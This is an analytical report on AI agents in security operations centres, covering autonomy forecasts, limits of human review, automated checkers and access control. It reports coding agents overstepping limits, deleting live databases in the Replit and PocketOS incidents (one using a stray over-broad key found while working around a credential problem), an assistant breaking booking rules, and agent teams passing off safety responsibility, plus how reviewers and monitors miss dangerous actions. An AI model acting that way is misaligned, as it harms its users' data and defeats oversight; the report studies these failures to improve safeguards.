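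Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions using only the text it received, which excluded any safeguards applied elsewhere, so the true level of supervision could be higher.

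Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving each step of a long task is tedious, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who see constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The threshold rule also explains why programmers can let agents act without approval. Suppose waiting for approval costs $1 of a programmer's time and undoing a bad edit costs $10. Skipping approval is worthwhile if the agent is right more than 91% of the time (10 / (10 + 1)). If a mistake would delete a customer database at a cost of $100,000, the agent would have to be right 99.999% of the time. Almost half of the actions Anthropic examined were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work.

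### Caution or growing autonomy

These findings support two forecasts. If SOCs treat AI agents as they treated SOAR, they will keep the approval step for years and lose some of the speed that automation offers. If they behave like coders, they will let agents make more decisions without approval as they gain experience, possibly before safeguards are in place.

SOAR is a limited guide to how much autonomy agents will get, because its playbooks didn't get better at judging alerts. If only 30% of a rule's alerts were real, that was still true after three years, and 30% is below the 67% threshold for isolating a production server automatically. An agent that investigates each alert first might raise the share to 90% among the cases it flags. Agents also keep improving, and delay does more harm as attackers get faster. All of this favours giving agents more autonomy than SOAR got.

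But 90% is below the 95% that a manager worried about blame might demand, and even with a better model, the SOC still needs permission to disconnect another department's server. A programmer can decide alone to turn off approval, while a SOC usually needs several people to agree. SOCs will therefore probably expand autonomy first for actions that cause little disruption, can be reversed and are within their own authority.

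Safeguards are already falling behind the use of AI, even where autonomy is limited. Active use of AI in security rose from 50% of respondents in the previous year's survey to 78% in Bromiley's, while the share with a formal AI risk programme rose only from 35% to 36%. About two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. A formal programme is a crude measure of safety, since a reliable way to undo actions may protect a company better than a policy document. But 39% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy, so many of them probably haven't decided which actions need approval.

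### Forecasts by type of action

The table gives the level of autonomy that most SOCs with AI agents will allow by the end of 2028. A survey of at least 100 such SOCs would be enough to check these predictions if it had a separate question for each action.

| Action | Level in most SOCs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up evidence | Act alone | 95% |
| Closing an alert as harmless | Act and report, or act alone | 75% |
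| Removing a phishing email from all mailboxes | Act and report, or act alone | 70% |
| Isolating an ordinary employee's laptop | Act and report, or act alone | 60% |
| Disabling an ordinary employee's account | Act and report, or act alone | 50% |
| Disabling an executive's account | Act after approval, or lower | 85% |
| Isolating a production server | Act after approval, or lower | 90% |

Four other predictions test whether autonomy is growing and whether safeguards are keeping up.

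1. When Darktrace next asks the same question, between 15% and 30% of respondents will say that AI can act independently in their SOC (70%). A figure above 40% would mean that SOCs are abandoning approval much faster than they did with SOAR.

2. In the 2027 SANS AI survey, more than 7% of AI users will call their deployment fully autonomous (75%), and fewer than half of practitioners will report a formal AI risk programme (85%).

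3. If Anthropic publishes comparable figures by the end of 2027, experienced users will let its coding agent run without manual approval in more than half of their sessions (85%). Better models and better automatic checks both push in this direction.

4. By the end of 2028, a company will publicly blame an outage of at least an hour on an AI agent that wrongly isolated a machine or disabled an account (75%). Other SOCs will probably respond by restricting that particular action, and most will keep letting agents close alerts.

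## Human review when output exceeds the time to check it

Human approval and checks on an agent's finished work protect a company only if the reviewer has time to look properly. SOC analysts were short of time long before AI agents arrived. When alerts multiply and almost all are harmless, analysts spend less time on each one and leave some unread, and their managers may switch off the rules that produce the alerts. AI agents can do much of the reading, but people then have to check the agents, and early evidence suggests that people do this badly.

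### How analysts get used to alerts

Some SOCs receive more alerts than people can read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC had collected over four years, or about 79,000 a day. At one second per alert, one person would need almost 22 hours to read a day's alerts.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by repeated alerts that turn out not to matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The 99% is one analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives, and the analyst added that "we still have to look at them". Estimates varied a lot. One survey respondent estimated that one in every 100 alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in every 200.

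Most of these alerts came from rules that worked as intended but caught legitimate activity. The analysts called these alerts "benign triggers". One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack. They were right to dismiss these alarms, but each dismissal made it easier to dismiss the next one without looking.

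*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this. Of the 18 SOC analysts and managers interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major issue. The difference may partly be one of definition, since an analyst who thinks of the furniture alarm as a correct alert won't count it as a false positive. The SOCs in the earlier study also kept adjusting their rules to remove harmless alerts. One manager said the SOC could remove all of them but would then miss some real attacks. Such adjustments visibly save time, but the SOC may never notice the attacks it misses as a result.

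Managers may also be slow to see that review is getting worse. Half of the analysts who discussed the subject with Kokulu and colleagues thought their SOC's performance metrics were poor, compared with 10% of managers. Managers were also more likely to want more automation (78% of managers, compared with 33% of analysts). These percentages come from ten or fewer people in each group, so they are only suggestive.

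Pressure can also lead analysts to forward too many alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues found this at outsourced SOCs, where analysts feared fines or looking incompetent. Forwarding an alarm to the customer protects the analyst, but the customer's staff then have to read it.

An analyst can judge an alert correctly without understanding it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms in their own SOC. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. So in at least 44% of answers, the verdict was right but the explanation was wrong or vague. An analyst could likewise agree with an AI agent's verdict without noticing that its reasoning was wrong.

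### Alerts that nobody investigates

The fullest recent figures on uninvestigated alerts come from Prophet Security's 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Kohgadai reports that the average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. The median is 22%, and 39% of respondents put the share at 30% or more.

At the survey's medians of 100 alerts a day and 45 minutes per investigation, investigating every alert would take 75 hours a day. That would require more than nine analysts working eight-hour shifts with no other duties, and 35% of the SOCs had fewer than ten full-time analysts.

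Sixty percent of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in twelve months. "Material" meant the alert risked exposing customer data, taking systems offline or disrupting the business, so the 60% is not a count of breaches. At organisations with more than 5,000 employees, which also have more alerts to miss, 46% reported three or more such alerts, compared with 13% at the smallest organisations.

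A figure on switched-off detection rules is less reliable. Augusto Barros, a product manager at Prophet Security, wrote in a sponsored article on Help Net Security that up to 40% of organisations had turned off rules because they lacked capacity. In Kohgadai's fuller account, the 40% had turned off a rule "or say they might", so the share that had done so could be much lower.

Kohgadai and Barros both accept that turning off a rule can be good engineering if its alerts are never useful, but that is hard to establish. If a rule fires 20 times a day and one in 5,000 of its alerts is a real attack, a team that reads every alert for a month has only an 11% chance of seeing a real one. A month of harmless alerts is therefore weak evidence that a rule is useless.

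Prophet Security benefits when the backlog looks large, but its figures seem milder than those from Phantom's 2016 survey.

### Alerts from the company's own AI

AI use elsewhere in a company also gives its SOC more alerts to review. A coding agent may open command shells, read stored passwords and download software, as an intruder does early in an attack. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts and found that 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from AI tools and agents. These alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026.

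Of the AI-related alerts, 94.1% were harmless and 5.8% pointed to a genuine risk, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off. About 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were real attacks. An analyst who learns to dismiss alerts from coding agents will usually be right, but will also dismiss alerts from an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

The article refers to alerts in "our system", so it probably comes from a company that handles alerts for customers and benefits when the volume seems to be exploding. It gives 685% both as the growth in the number of alerts and as the growth in their share of the total. If the figure is for the number, new customers could account for some of the growth. SOCs can also write exceptions for the coding agents they know about, so these alerts may grow more slowly than AI use.

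### Fifty hours of checking a day

If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 hours a day, or the full working time of more than six people. Few companies would pay for that, so most would check a sample.

Checking a random 5% of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions takes 2.5 hours. If one decision in 200 is wrong, the chance that a day's 50 checked decisions include at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. The reviewer will come across a mistake about once every four working days, and by then the agent will have made about 20.

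| Decisions a day | Share checked | Minutes per check | Hours of checking a day | Mistakes a day that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | All | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | All | 3 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 3 | 2.5 | about 50 |

Random samples are better for measuring an agent's error rate than for catching its mistakes. After 20 working days, the reviewer will have checked 1,000 decisions and found about five mistakes. That gives only a rough estimate, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 600 to one in 90.

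A typical SOC can still keep up with reviewing an AI agent's verdicts. At 100 alerts a day, an analyst who spent three minutes on each verdict would finish in five hours. But three minutes may only be enough to read the agent's summary, and at 15 minutes each, the same 100 verdicts would take 25 hours. In Prophet Security's survey, 57% of AI users said that a person must review every verdict before the alert is closed, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, 19% relied on the vendor's own accuracy figures, and 5% had no formal process.

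A review requirement also doesn't show how carefully reviewers read. If one output in 200 contains a mistake, a careful reviewer reads for ten hours on average to find one. A colleague who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time and finishes much earlier. A manager who looks only at speed and agreement with the agent will probably prefer the colleague.

In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, SOC practitioners' concern shifted from harmless alerts that waste time to real attacks that staff miss because they trust a model too much. The interviewers asked about over-reliance as one of five listed risks, which may have made it more prominent. Despite this concern, practitioners were very willing to adopt language models and said competition left them few alternatives.

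### What people approve when agents ask

Coding agents provide the best data on how people review AI, because they ask permission often and software records the answers. When Anthropic first described Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, users were accepting 93% of permission requests. By August, they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

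A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would accept them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests they look harder at plans. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

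The human testers caught six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have helped very little. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. But in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

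Programmers' own accounts are less alarming. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder when an agent asked to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. If that is true, reviewers are most likely to miss dangerous commands that look routine.

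Some requests are also impossible to judge from what the user sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks ordinary, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the file.

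People without a software background also approve a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or deny each action allowed those seven 40% of the time. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, because there were so few requests. Participants may have liked some of the extra actions, since 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. They allowed the other six 32% of the time, and some let the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

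Yan also let some participants write their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that the agent asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the agent was already under control, but Yan didn't test this. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

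Asking more often can therefore make people less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough sense of how much. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them dangerous, and a person must approve every action but refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones, one dangerous action is stopped every four days. If a filter sends the person only 50 of those actions, including three dangerous ones, and the person refuses 17% of the dangerous ones, one is stopped about every two days. The filter roughly doubles the number of dangerous actions stopped, with a twentieth of the requests, but most dangerous actions still go through in both cases.

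Some products already request approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it ran in a sandbox, where it can act freely but can't reach anything outside. Other products have people approve a whole plan. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews each action that affects other teams, which seems a sensible use of limited attention.

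A SOC can also change when its reviewers see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide for themselves first. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when an answer is much easier to check than to work out. An analyst can't investigate every alert before seeing the verdict, but could do so for a few each day. This would probably have helped the analysts in Bono's phishing trial, who often accepted the agent's mistakes.

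### What happens to analysts' skills

Over time, people may also lose the ability to spot an agent's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep only through practice, which the automation has removed. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

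Junior SOC analysts have usually learned from the work that agents now take over. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes analysts who handle the same phishing email dozens of times until they know what normal looks like. In Bainbridge's terms, today's senior analysts are the first to supervise the automation, so a SOC could run well for years before anyone noticed that their replacements were less skilled.

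Swimlane surveyed 500 security staff in the US and UK in August and September 2026, all at organisations that use AI. In *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*, Kitson (2026) reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was holding them back. The two groups were almost equally likely to say that AI had made their jobs more satisfying (92% and 91%), so a manager can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether staff are still learning.

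*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92% of respondents believed they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Neither Bono's analysts nor Anthropic's testers came close to that figure in practice. Those tests used different tasks, and people who can generally spot mistakes may still miss many of them, but the gap is a good reason to test reviewers instead of relying on their own assessments. About a fifth of Swimlane's respondents named over-reliance as their biggest worry, more than chose any other concern.

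Of the whole sample, 47% expected a harder path into the profession, with 37% predicting higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% predicting fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Swimlane has little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks of automation, but its recommendation to make AI oversight a formal job serves its own interests because its products need overseers.

The survey measured opinions about skill and didn't test anyone. Routine triage may also teach analysts less than people remember. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts with more expertise did not explain alarms more accurately, although their study of 12 people is too small to settle the question. In a 2025 survey by the security company Abnormal AI, which Muncaster also cites, 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers.

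SOCs can also replace the lost practice with staged investigations. Two a week, at 45 minutes each, would take an analyst 90 minutes. They could include far more real attacks than ordinary triage does, and managers could see from the results which analysts need help. The study by Stevens and colleagues suggests that this can work, but that a busy organisation may not keep it up.

### Letting agents do the checking

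Supporters of AI agents can fairly reply that critics compare the agents with a careful analyst who reads every alert, and few SOCs have one. If a SOC leaves 22% of its alerts uninvestigated and real attacks are spread evenly among all alerts, its analysts can't catch more than 78% of attacks. An agent that reads every alert and misses one attack in ten would do better. But analysts skip the least suspicious alerts, which probably contain fewer attacks, so the agent's advantage would be smaller.

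Agents also give analysts time for harder work. In Swimlane's survey, 35% said they had more time to investigate complex threats. Kohgadai reports that 49% of teams that hunt for hidden attackers at least once a week had found something their tools had missed, compared with 8% of teams that never hunt. Teams that never hunt shouldn't have found anything by hunting, so some respondents probably read the question loosely. Teams with more staff may also hunt more and find more, so the survey doesn't show that buying an agent will bring this benefit.

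A second AI model could do most of the checking. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, five of them wrong, and the checker performs as well as auto mode did in Anthropic's tests, it will flag 89% of the wrong decisions and 0.4% of the right ones. A person could review those eight or so flagged decisions in 25 minutes, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. About half of them would be real mistakes, so the reviewer would have good reason to stay alert. About one mistake every two days would get through, compared with five a day without checks.

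Those rates come from coding commands, and security verdicts may be harder to check. Auto mode also did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A checker in a SOC could similarly treat a suspicious login as authorised by an administrator when it was not.

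The calculation also assumes that the checker doesn't share the agent's blind spots. If both models rely on the same outdated list of administrators, both will clear an attacker who uses a former administrator's account. If shared blind spots cut the checker's catch rate from 89% to 50%, it would miss two or three mistakes a day. A checker from a different developer might help, but it won't correct a wrong fact that both models read. SOCs therefore still need people to investigate a few cleared alerts from scratch, using evidence that the agent didn't choose.

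An AI checker is still more promising than SOAR was, because it can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic's results suggest that it is already safer than a typical tired human for routine approvals. People would then spend their time on the decisions it flags, planted mistakes and a small random sample.

### What reviewers will do and miss

SOCs will probably give up on having people check everything, and many will do so before they have tested what replaces it.

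1. In Prophet Security's 2027 survey, fewer than half of AI users will say that a person must review every verdict before closure (70%). The share was 57% in 2026, and it should fall as agents become more accurate and handle more alerts.

2. In the same survey, the average share of alerts that nobody investigates will be below 28% (80%). Some of the improvement will come from counting an alert as investigated when only an agent has looked at it.

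3. When independent researchers next hide a dangerous command among routine permission requests and test at least 100 people, fewer than half will refuse it (85%). If the researchers also test an automated check, it will catch more than the people do (90%).

4. If Swimlane repeats its survey by the end of 2027, more than 85% of respondents will again be confident that they can spot a wrong recommendation (85%), and more than 24% will say that AI limits their skills (60%).

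5. By the end of 2028, researchers will have published a test of how well analysts who learned the job with AI detect attacks without it (45%). If they compare them with analysts who learned by hand, those who learned with AI will do worse (70%). The gap will probably be smaller where the SOC ran regular exercises, but few studies will be large enough to show it.

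## Access rights, change control and responsibility

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the damage depends on what the software had access to, how far the mistake spread before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. The precautions that limit this damage are much older than AI agents, but many security teams took only some of them when using SIEM and SOAR.

### Why automation collects keys

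A SOAR platform has to log in to every tool it controls, so it stores a password or an API key (a string that identifies one program to another) for each. According to Splunk's documentation, its SOAR product can hold credentials for firewalls, mail servers and Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to control who can log in to their networks. Splunk also warns that it can't secure the product against an attacker who controls the computer it runs on. GuidePoint Security's *Protect Your SOAR* says that anyone who obtains the stored keys could change accounts, open network ports and alter the signatures that security tools use to recognise attacks.

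Each playbook needs only a little of this access. The phishing playbook in the accounts clerk's case searches mailboxes and deletes emails, while the playbook for malicious insiders disables accounts. If both use the same Microsoft key, the key has to allow everything either one does, so a faulty phishing playbook could disable accounts. As the team adds playbooks, it also gives the key more permissions, which remain until somebody remembers to remove them.

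Sharing keys between playbooks saves work. The 60 playbooks in the earlier maintenance budget would need 20 keys if they shared one per tool, but 300 if each had its own key for each of the five tools it uses. Teams that share integrations are therefore tempted to keep one powerful key per tool. They can share the code and still issue separate keys, but someone has to manage those keys.

Another option is to have an API gateway manage the keys instead of the SOAR platform, as a US research programme did in an experiment described in IACD's *Securing Automation With API Gateways*. The gateway could apply rules about which requests to allow, and it logged every request in a SIEM, so the researchers could detect many kinds of improper use. However, a gateway also keeps all the keys in one place, so it needs as much protection as the SOAR platform did.

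### Six precautions

| Precaution | What it means for the phishing playbook |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can delete a reported email but can't disable an account |
| Separate identity | Its deletions appear in the mail system under its own name |
| Logs | Staff can see which emails it deleted, and it can't edit that record |
| Staged release | A new version handles one department's reports before everyone else's |
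| Undo | Staff can restore a deleted email for several days |
| Named owner | One person approves changes and answers for mistakes |

Nobody seems to have counted how many SOAR users gave each playbook its own identity and only the access it needed. The nearest figure comes from a survey about non-human identities, the accounts that software uses. SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities* reports that 51% of respondents named unclear ownership and excessive permissions as major problems. SOAR accounts are only one kind of non-human identity, and respondents who named these problems may still handle them fairly well.

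There is better evidence on how teams change detection rules. In the survey by SANS and Anvilogic, 62% of practitioners kept their rules under version control, which lets a team restore earlier versions, 58% had a colleague review changes, and 42% used automated pipelines (Anvilogic, 2026). When asked what held them back, 72% cited a lack of time and resources and 61% cited a lack of skills.

Automated testing may be rarer still. Axoflow, which sells software for managing security data, discusses a survey in which 38% of those who answered the questions on these practices tested their rules automatically before release. Almost a third of respondents skipped those questions, and if none of them used automated tests, the overall share was about a quarter.

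*Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026) describes a team without these habits. After something goes wrong, the team discovers that someone edited a rule in the live SIEM six weeks earlier, with no record, no review and no way to restore the old version. The article calls this normal in most organisations. This seems to conflict with the 62% of survey respondents who use version control, but people who answer surveys about detection engineering probably work in better-organised teams than most.

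ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise every organisation to name one accountable owner for its SIEM or SOAR platform. The owner should belong to the team that maintains the platform and be a permanent member of the group that approves changes to the organisation's systems. The owner would then hear about a renamed field or a retired server before it broke a detection rule.

### The CrowdStrike outage

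On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint security software, which protects individual computers, crashed Windows machines around the world. No SOAR playbook or AI agent was involved, but the case is still useful for judging automation because the faulty file contained detection data, which CrowdStrike released with fewer precautions than program code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definition file allowed each detection of this type to use 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.

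The mismatch did no harm for months because every test, including all 12 automated ones, and every detection that CrowdStrike released at first had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value.

One of two detections released on 19 July did specify a value for the 21st field. When the program tried to read that field, it went past the end of its list and read memory it shouldn't have. This crashed the whole computer because part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

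CrowdStrike's validator, which checked updates before release, passed this one. It compared the update with the definition file, which also listed 21 input fields, but did not check whether the program could run the update. CrowdStrike had tested the first detection of this type in the program itself, but relied on the validator for later ones.

The update reached so many computers because CrowdStrike didn't release this kind of data in stages, and customers couldn't delay such updates then, though they can now. Only Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS don't use the file. By 29 July, about 99% as many Windows installations were online as in the week before the update.

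If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, the update would probably have crashed about 1% as many. Releasing updates in stages delays new protection, which matters when an attack is spreading. But this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), so a few hours' delay would have done little harm.

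CrowdStrike has since corrected the count, made the program check the length of its list, and begun testing every new detection in the program that will run it. It also releases detections in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The company wrote its own account of the failure, but in it the company mostly admits that checks were missing, and it hired two outside firms to review the code.

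An AI agent's instructions are also data that change what software does. A vendor could add one sentence telling its agent to treat logins from a certain cloud provider as harmless, and the change could affect every customer within minutes. Nothing would crash, so the fault might last much longer than CrowdStrike's. In a staged release, the vendor would first apply the new sentence to, say, 5% of alerts and compare the verdicts with those from the old instructions.

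### Whose account does the agent use?

The most detailed survey of agents' access is *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance. It covers 228 IT and security professionals, who responded in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Baron asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, and respondents could choose several answers. Only 36% said the agent had a dedicated identity, while 52% said it used an application's identity, 43% a shared account, and 31% a human user's account. An agent that works through an employee's account can do anything the employee can, and the logs may attribute its actions to the employee.

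About 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though 53% agreed only "somewhat". The work of setting up access helps explain this. Borrowing an existing account takes minutes, but three quarters of the respondents who could estimate the time needed to set up and maintain an agent's logins said it was at least a day per agent.

Some of the survey's headlines overstate its results. According to the summary, 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do, but that figure covers everyone who didn't say they could do so "very clearly". Another headline is that no single team owns agents' access. Respondents named different teams, most often security (28%), development (21%) and IT (19%), but they work for different organisations, each of which may have a clear owner. Only 9% said there was no clear owner.

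Responsibility for mistakes is less settled. When asked who was responsible for an agent's unwanted action, 15% of respondents didn't know and 9% said several teams shared the responsibility. A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, though managing credentials may not have been part of some respondents' jobs. Still, 57% were at least moderately confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access, and some of them had probably done little to check.

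Fewer organisations keep an inventory of their agents than assign owners to them. Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity software, cites another Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their active agents. Only 28% could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in every environment. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them. The difference between 28% and 69% probably comes from the wording, since a company may be able to trace actions in its main systems but not everywhere.

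In a third survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. The 82% partly reflects good work, because a company has to search for unknown agents before it can report them. These agents resemble the individual AI use outside defined workflows that Crowley found in SOCs. The survey also found that many agents keep their permissions after people stop using them.

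### Three accidents

In each incident below, an agent with enough access to do harm was trying to do what its user wanted, and no attacker was involved.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could still make them. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent's account should have been able to read the live database during the freeze but not change it.

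PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. A coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. While looking for a workaround, it found a key to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. According to Techzine, the key was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The agent used it to delete the live database.

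Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered keys limited to a single project, but the key in this case covered the customer's whole account, and Railway accepts that its website didn't make the choice obvious. People who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command deleted the data at once. PocketOS therefore lacked two precautions, least privilege and undo. The backups also seemed to have disappeared, but Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms.

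The third case is much smaller. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put that person back. If the assistant was using an ordinary customer's login, the booking system should have refused both changes. Nobody had tested whether it would, perhaps because few customers would have thought to try them.

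The PocketOS case also shows one difference between agents and playbooks. A playbook uses only the credentials its author gave it, so an old key in a forgotten file does no harm unless an attacker finds it. An agent that can read files may find the key and use it. A company that wants to limit an agent's access therefore has to restrict the agent's own account and search the computer it works on for stray credentials.

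### When every agent leaves safety to another

Responsibility can also get lost among agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for at most 14, half that number.

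Teams of agents chose less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent.

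Srinivasan and colleagues then used another AI model to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data. When they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

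Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including a group chat, reviews between agents, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, teams with both a safety lead and written requirements did at least as well as single agents. Having a safety lead without the written requirements still helped with most models.

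The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and it assumed that a single agent strikes the right balance between safety and cost. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but a company might want a different balance for other tasks. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has little to gain from showing that its models become less careful in teams.

The same thing could happen in some AI SOC products, which have separate agents for triage, investigation and response. The triage agent may assume that the investigation agent will notice a missing login history, while the investigation agent assumes that triage has already checked. A SOC could make one agent responsible for the final verdict, but giving it the safety lead's freedom to change any file would conflict with least privilege. The SOC could instead let this agent read all the evidence and block any action, but not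 disable accounts itself. It is unclear whether that would work as well, because having programmers report problems to a manager who couldn't edit files did not reliably help.

### What the official advice asks for

The most complete official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, list every agent in a registry and refuse access to unlisted agents. Credentials should expire when the job is done. Agents should start with little access and gain more as they prove reliable, and they shouldn't be able to write to the logs that record their actions. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

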